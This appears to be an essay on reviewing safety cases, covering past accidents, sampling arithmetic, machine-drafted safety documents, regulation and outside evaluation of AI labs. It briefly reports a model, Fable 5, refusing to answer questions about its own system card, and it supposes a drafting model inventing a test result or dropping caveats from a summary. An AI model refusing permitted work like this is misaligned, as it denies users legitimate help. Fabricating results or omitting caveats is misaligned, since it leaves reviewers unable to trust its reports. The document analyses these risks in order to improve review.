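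Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists a dozen faults he found in military safety cases generally, not only in the Nimrod's. Consultants padded the cases to give them a "thud factor" and to justify their own invoices. Writers gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but seldom whether the argument was right. The crews and engineers who knew the Nimrod best had no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed.

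### Safety work that cannot find a fault

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, studied four later or better-documented failures to find out why competent people would spend years on work like this. They call it "probative blindness" when an activity gives people more confidence in safety than its power to reveal real problems justifies. The clearest case is a test that would have come out the same way whether or not the system was dangerous.

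One example is the Boeing 787, whose lithium batteries failed twice in January 2013. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had scanned every battery for manufacturing defects and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found the scanners' resolution was too low to show the defects. GS Yuasa had also driven a nail through one cell and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit would not spread to the others. The company Thales relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the regulator reviewed Boeing's analysis. Although each analysis seemed to confirm the one before it, they all depended on the nail test.

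A long risk assessment also missed an important failure on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The 472-page document covered the control system for the rig's blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well in an emergency. It did not consider the way the device failed in 2010, when a buckled pipe was too hard to cut.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to such work, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a shift of attention from safety to compliance, too few people with the right skills, and no time or money to fix any problem that turns up. They are right to call these cautious hypotheses, because they chose cases that had ended in accidents and worked backwards from investigators' reports. Their study therefore can't show how often the same conditions lead to no harm.

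Rae, David Provan and others described a related idea, safety clutter, which means procedures, documents and activities that people produce or carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the actual work safer. *Safety clutter* (2026), by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises how clutter accumulates. People duplicate work, apply rules where they don't belong, and specify simple tasks in too much detail. Adding a safety task is also easier than removing one, because an accident prompts new requirements but hardly anything prompts a company to look for old ones it could drop.

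Raheemy and colleagues ran three focus groups with construction safety specialists and visited 11 building sites. They found that much clutter consists of useful activities done badly, for example with forms too long for anyone to use. Companies therefore can't just throw out whole categories of paperwork. They also accept that nobody has yet shown that clutter causes serious injuries. It is easier to believe that clutter takes time and attention from other safety work.

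### What cheap drafting makes better or worse

Nobody has measured the effect of language models on these problems, but the direction is fairly easy to guess for most of them.

| Problem | Likely effect of cheap drafting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length for show | Worse | Another hundred pages cost almost nothing |
| Attention to compliance instead of safety | Worse | A model can fill in every required heading, whatever is known about the system |
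| Outsourced thinking | Worse | A team can get a finished draft without studying the hazards |
| Duplicated statements | Either | A model repeats itself readily but can also find repetitions |
| Shortage of skilled people | Better, in part | Engineers can spend less time on formatting and updating |
| Documents that go out of date on a shelf | Better | Each revision costs less |
| Obscure language | Better | A model can rewrite a passage for a particular reader |
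| Belief that the system is safe anyway | Little change | The belief affects what people ask the model to write |

Having to write every page, or pay a consultant to do it, used to put some limit on the length of a safety case. A language model removes almost all of the writer's work, but each page still takes about as much effort to read. A team may also find it hard to cut a long draft, because people will blame an engineer who deletes a page that later turns out to matter, but nobody gets blamed for leaving in a useless one.

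Models could also help with late findings, which are sometimes ignored because addressing them means reopening a document that took years to finish. A model removes much of the work of revising the document, but not the work of redesigning the aircraft or retraining the AI model, which is usually greater.

Easier drafting could also create more chains like the one behind the 787's batteries. Suppose a developer's safety case, risk report and compliance file all state that M gives novices no significant practical help, and each cites one of the others. A reader might count three sources, but the only evidence for the claim is the trial by Hong and colleagues. Reviewers should count the tests behind a claim and ignore how many documents repeat it.

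### What a random sample can find

Reviewers who can't check everything may decide to check a random sample. Suppose that 2% of the statements in a document are wrong and a reviewer checks 150 at random. Each has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The length of the document hardly affects this result, just as an opinion poll needs about the same number of people in a small country as in a large one. But length matters a lot if the reviewer is worried about one particular error, such as a false statement that would invalidate the whole argument, because the chance that the sample includes it is 150 divided by the number of statements in the document.

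| Statements in the document | Wrong statements, at 2% | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance that the sample includes the one fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 96% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 95% | 1.5% |

Checking a random sample of statements is a good way to learn whether a document is careless, but a poor way to learn whether its conclusion is safe to rely on. If a reviewer finds no errors in 150 statements, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2%, which still allows almost 200 errors in a document of 10,000 statements.

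To have the same 15% chance of checking the statement that contains the fatal error in the longer document, the reviewer would have to check 1,500 statements. At 15 minutes each, this would take more than nine working weeks instead of about one. If a developer's documents grow tenfold and it adds no reviewers, the chance that any given statement is checked therefore falls by 90%, even if the average statement is as accurate as before.

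The reviewer can do much better by choosing which claims to check. Suppose they check the 50 claims that would do the most damage if false, then use the other 100 checks on a random sample of the rest. Their chance of finding at least one ordinary error falls from 95% to about 87%, but they are certain to check the fatal error if it is among the 50. Even if the 50 include it only half the time, the chance of checking it rises from 1.5% to about 50%.

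Software can add to this by doing the mechanical parts of the five-step evidence check on every statement. A language model can also read every statement, though its false alarms would take up some of the reviewer's time, as they do in large transcript scans. None of these methods will find information that a document leaves out. A reviewer could have verified every sentence in the 472-page assessment without learning that a buckled pipe might stop the blowout preventer from working.

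### Limits on length

Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be succinct and "document-lite", and that the people who run the equipment have a major part in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would manage risk rather than assume safety. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2014) records that the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

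Lord Cullen had reached a similar view about length after the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Haddon-Cave recalls that Cullen thought a safety case need only name the methods used and say where to find the details. This seems the right kind of limit, because it shortens what the decision-maker reads without destroying any records. Limiting the records themselves would be a mistake, since an investigator may need any of them.

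Page limits also used to make writers decide what mattered most. A language model can now cut 300 pages to 30 on request, so a short document no longer shows that anyone made that decision. Writers can also move material to another document, as Anthropic does when the Fable 5.1 card refers readers to the August risk report. Anyone who wants the whole argument then has to read both, so a page limit should cover everything a decision-maker needs to read.

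### Ranking claims by consequence

The case for ranking claims follows from the sampling arithmetic. A correct ranking would have helped with the Nimrod, where the fatal hazard, H73, was one entry among many. The project team did eventually rank H73, but wrongly. A bad ranking can do more harm than none, because it gives people a reason to stop looking at the claim that matters.

Two precautions would help. First, someone other than the author should rank the claims by asking, for each one, whether the top claim would still hold if that claim were false. In the case for M, the sub-claim about novices would rank first, and the number of people in the trial much lower. Second, reviewers should draw the random sample from the claims ranked as unimportant, as in the example above. If one of these turns out to matter, the ranking should be redone.

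A model could propose a ranking, and for 10,000 statements it would have to do most of the sorting. People who know how the system works in practice should still go through the top of the list and say what is missing. The crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, could have pointed out the fuel leaks in this way.

### Reporting only what changed

Developers that release a model every few weeks repeat a lot of material, so it makes sense to publish a full report from time to time and only the changes in between. Mowshowitz already reads the cards for what has changed, and a list of changes would save him from searching for them.

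The space shuttle shows how this can go wrong. NASA's engineers had originally required that no debris come off the shuttle's external fuel tank, but pieces of insulating foam came off flight after flight. Each review compared the latest damage with earlier damage and found nothing much worse. According to Rae and Alexander, the briefing slides for the flight in late 2002 described the tank as safe to fly with "no new concerns (and no added risk)". An accompanying report put the chance of losing no foam from the area in question at 99%, based on a selective sample of flights. Investigators later estimated that the piece of foam had about a 10% chance of coming off. On the next mission it hit Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

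Each of those reviews could have been accurate about what had changed, because the mistake was in the baseline, which nobody rechecked. The same could easily happen with AI developers' documents. METR concluded that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and any later document that listed only changes from that report would carry over the understatement. An unchanged claim can also lose its support, as the sub-claim about novices did when models improved.

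A report of changes should therefore state when each important unchanged claim was last checked against the evidence, and for which model version. Readers could then see that the evidence about novices dates from the summer of 2025. The developer should also redo the full argument at fixed intervals, even if nothing seems to have changed.

### Machine summaries

The quickest way through 319 pages is to ask a model what they contain. Mowshowitz did some of this for the Fable 5 card. Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from answering questions about its own card, so he used Opus 4.8, which he thought did a fine job. Fable 5 then helped with his draft. He also read the card himself and knew its predecessors well, so he was more likely to notice a strange answer than a manager with an hour to spare before a meeting.

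Anyone who relies on a machine's summary must also trust the machine to choose which parts of the document they should read. People's summaries have flaws too, and the accidents studied by Rae and Alexander suggest what to look for. While Columbia was in orbit, the engineers who analysed the foam strike were not very confident in their findings, but most of their doubt was missing from the results that reached the managers. In an Australian home insulation programme, industry representatives told officials about deaths among installers in New Zealand. The officials' records reduced the discussion to short items about training, and four installers later died.

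In both cases the summary kept the conclusion and left out the uncertainty, which is also an easy mistake for a language model to make. If the summary of the case for M leaves out the date of the trial, the manager will not know to ask about it. A developer can test for such omissions with little effort by listing the caveats attached to the 50 most important claims, having the model summarise the document several times without seeing the list, and counting how many of the caveats the summaries include.

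Using the model as an index is probably safer. The reviewer asks where the document discusses an attacker's access to a laboratory, and the model gives only page numbers. A wrong page number does little harm, because the reviewer opens the page and sees the mistake. A missed passage is harder to notice, so if the model finds none, it is worth doing a word search for "laboratory".

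## Who signs, what the law requires and who verifies

A manager who approves a safety document after reading only a model's summary is as accountable for it as one who read every page. Laws on AI safety documents place duties on companies, and some require a named person to sign. They mostly do not address whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires providers to write technical documentation for high-risk systems. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include the system's design, testing, risk control and data, and any changes made over its life. Providers must keep the file for ten years.

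The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2027 for AI inside products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. Parliament and Council both backed new dates of December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second. Providers can check the consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to their category.

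Annex IV requires a provider to describe its testing procedures and to include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A provider that used a model to run or score its tests therefore has to describe this, but it does not have to disclose that a model drafted the file. For example, a model completed the citations in Deloitte's report, and Annex IV would not require a provider to disclose that use.

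The provider is responsible for errors. It must issue a declaration of conformity that gives the name and function of the person who signed it, and by issuing the declaration it assumes responsibility for meeting the Act's requirements. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If it gives authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%. These limits are the same whether a person or a model made the mistake. The provider might try to recover its losses from the company that sold it the drafting tool.

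Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. This protects a recruiter who sees a hiring system's rankings, for example, but not an engineer who reviews a machine-written file about that system, because the drafting model is usually not a high-risk system itself. A company that wants similar protection for its reviewers has to arrange it voluntarily.

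Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to generate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if people have reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A system card arguably falls under this duty, but a laboratory would normally qualify for the exception, which sets no standard for how thorough the review must be.

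### General-purpose models in the EU and California

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Many follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a model report before putting a model on the market. In it they describe the model, explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and include any available reports from outside evaluators. The code does not require them to disclose machine drafting. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

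California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer could fall outside the law. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

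SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The word "misleading" matters because a true statement can mislead, as METR thought Anthropic's "less than two" did.

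A statement does not break this rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a model drafts a transparency report and invents a test result, and the developer publishes the report believing the result is real. That would be good faith, but a court might not consider it reasonable to publish a figure that nobody had checked against the log. A record of the checks would therefore be useful evidence for the developer, although SB 53 doesn't require one for this purpose.

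The law's future is uncertain. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order to combat state regulation of AI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal lawsuits or legislation could overturn it.

| Document | Status | Must the company disclose machine drafting? | Who is liable for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
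| Technical documentation (EU) | Required for high-risk systems from the applicable date | No, but it must describe tests that a model ran or scored | The provider |
| Model report (EU) | Part of a voluntary code that supports binding duties | No | The model's provider |
| Transparency report (California) | Required of large developers | No | The developer |
| Published AI-generated text on matters of public interest (EU) | Required | Yes, unless people reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility | Whoever used AI to produce and publish it |

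### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear operators have long had to justify their safety in writing, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has published guidance that covers using AI to do so. *Safety cases*, a guide for ONR inspectors issued in June 2026, says operators should be open about "where and how" they used AI in preparing a safety case, for example in drafting text, compiling arguments or safety analysis. Operators should also oversee the work closely enough to be sure that the material suits its purpose.

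This is an expectation, not a law. The site licence legally requires the operator to have an adequate safety case, and the operator keeps that duty even if it names an employee as the "safety case owner". ONR merged two older guides into this one and, apart from the guidance on AI, made no fundamental changes to its standards. It calls the AI guidance initial, pending a revision of its wider safety principles, which it hoped to publish in December.

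The guide's older expectations about ownership may be harder for a machine-drafted case to meet. An operator has to understand its safety case, including the assumptions and limits, and have the technical ability to act on others' work. ONR had contractors in mind, but the same test can be applied to a language model's work. An operator whose engineers can't explain a model's argument fails the test, even if the argument is correct. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as practical documents that operators use, rather than ones written mainly to satisfy the regulator.

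In its consultation on the revised principles, ONR (2026) disclosed that it had used AI to improve the drafting, with human oversight, but did not say which tool or for which passages. The principles aren't a safety case, so ONR broke no rule, but an operator that disclosed only this much about a safety case would hardly have explained "where and how" it had used AI.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no comparable rule on its AI pages. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI* says that the agency does not regulate AI as a separate technology but considers how companies use it in activities the agency already regulates. NRC reports that a review of its rules and more than 500 guides, published in October 2024, found them generally sufficient, though some areas could need more guidance. In newer material, the agency writes "SI", for super intelligence, where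 it used to write "AI". NRC's *Super Intelligence* attributes the change to an executive order of September 29, 2026.

The review mainly concerned AI in the operation and analysis of nuclear plants. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, presented nine options for follow-up guidance and warned that without guidance, applicants and evaluators both struggle to judge whether a submission is complete. The working group ranked making no change among its less desirable options.

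General rules partly fill this gap. The NRC has long required applicants to submit information that is complete and accurate in all material respects, and has required reactor applicants to sign under oath or affirmation. An officer who signs a reactor application drafted by a model therefore swears to it just as they would if a person had written it, and the applicant is liable for its contents.

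The US Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar have already used an AI tool to turn existing safety documents into a chapter of a reactor licence application. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the tool wrote the 208 pages in about a day, while the department estimated that a team of people would need four to six weeks. An expert judged the result to be about what one would expect of a first issue.

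The comparison overstates the tool's advantage, because the day covers only the drafting. Experts had already written the source documents and the instructions that made the tool cite its sources and check its own work. The department plans to move experts' time from drafting to review, where people are prone to automation bias.

The tool also had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit, which the plant must not exceed, from its operating range, where the plant normally runs. If a draft confused the two, an operator could treat a dangerous temperature as an ordinary one. Both numbers could be in the source documents and correctly cited, so a program that only compared figures would not detect the error.

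FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* lists the NRC among the collaborators and quotes an NRC official who says experts are "always validating" AI outputs. The NRC also uses AI in its own reviews. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that the agency's chief data officer credits AI with shortening review times. One model could therefore draft an application for reviewers who rely on another, and the two models might share blind spots. In September, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that the agency's new AI strategy was months away.

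AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes more likely where even small ones can matter, and that licensing depends on operators taking responsibility for their risks. The Nuclear Institute's strategy for the British industry instead recommends guidance on using generative AI for technical documents and safety cases. A ban would be hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably tell which paragraphs a model wrote. ONR's approach seems better to me than silence or a ban, although it too depends on operators disclosing honestly.

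### Outside evaluators

AI laboratories mostly get outside scrutiny from organisations they have invited in, on terms they have negotiated, whereas a nuclear regulator can demand evidence and refuse permission.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because bank examiners work for an agency with legal powers, while METR's staff are there by Anthropic's agreement and can't stop a release.

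OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delayed finding may come out after a newer model has replaced the one it concerns.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
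|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within the scope agreed with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Required by law? | No | No |

Readers can easily overlook the scope of an assessment. Apollo's four claims concern deception and subversion, so a favourable report from Apollo would not support a claim that a model gives novices no practical help with biological weapons. A safety document that mentions outside evaluators should therefore state, next to each important claim, whether any of them examined it, on which model version, and whether the company removed anything from their report. "METR reviewed our risk report" is too vague to rely on, because METR has sometimes reviewed only one section.

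Redactions are harder to deal with because a reader can't judge the importance of missing evidence. A company could let the evaluator state whether the redactions change its conclusion, without revealing the evidence. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

### The British proposal for a regulator

Governments also often depend on developers to invite them in. Hatheway notes that the US testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, and auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power.

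The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill in its November 2026 report, *Guardrails for Growth*. In October it had called Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing, partly to ask whether independent testing before release should be compulsory, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety thresholds and judges whether it has met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

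The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Two of them concern safety documents directly: nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and no law requires an independently scrutinised safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would supply technical evidence.

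Independent verification would address the main weakness in the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is that the company can decline them. It would not automatically solve the problem of volume, because a regulator that received a 300-page file for every model could, like other reviewers, check only a sample of the claims. It would need enough staff to check the ones that matter most.

British governments normally reply to select committees within two months, so a formal response would usually come in January 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The committee's proposed regulator therefore looks unlikely to be set up soon.

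### The sign-off record

Until the law requires more, an organisation has to decide what to record when somebody signs. A useful record fits on one or two pages and shows a later reader who or what did each part of the work. The entries below use the case for M as an example. "Required" means a law requires the item for at least some systems, "expected" refers to ONR's guide for nuclear safety cases, and everything else is only recommended.

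| Entry | Example for M | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What a machine wrote | A model drafted the summary of the biology trial and formatted the references. Engineers wrote the claims and assumptions. | Expected by ONR. Required in the EU for some published text that nobody reviewed. Otherwise recommended |
| Which model | Exact name and version, date, full prompt, and the files it could read | Recommended |
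| Machine-made test records | Which models ran or scored tests, and how much of each transcript they read | Required for high-risk systems in the EU as part of describing the tests, though not in this detail |
| Model review | Two models, one run each, with the first outputs attached | Recommended |
| Checks on the evidence | 150 statements checked, three wrong figures corrected. The trial used models from summer 2025, not M. | Signed test reports required for high-risk systems in the EU. The rest recommended |
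| Human review | Names and hours. Reviewers found 26 of 40 planted errors. | Recommended |
| Outside evaluation | None of the biology claims | The EU code asks signatories for available evaluators' reports. Otherwise recommended |
| Remaining doubts | Nobody has tested whether M helps novices, or helps an attacker find a laboratory | Expected by ONR. Otherwise recommended |
| Who accepts responsibility | Name, role, date, and a digital fingerprint of the exact file | Name and function required on an EU declaration of conformity. Otherwise mostly recommended |

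The digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the text. It prevents the confusion that arose when Anthropic corrected its system card but left the original date on the cover. If a reviewer objected and the signer overruled them, the organisation should also record both names and the reason.

The person who signs should have the authority to refuse and enough time to read the evidence behind the most important claims. In this example they would have good reason to refuse, because the record shows that the trial did not test M. A manager who signed anyway would have little basis for blaming the model that drafted the document.
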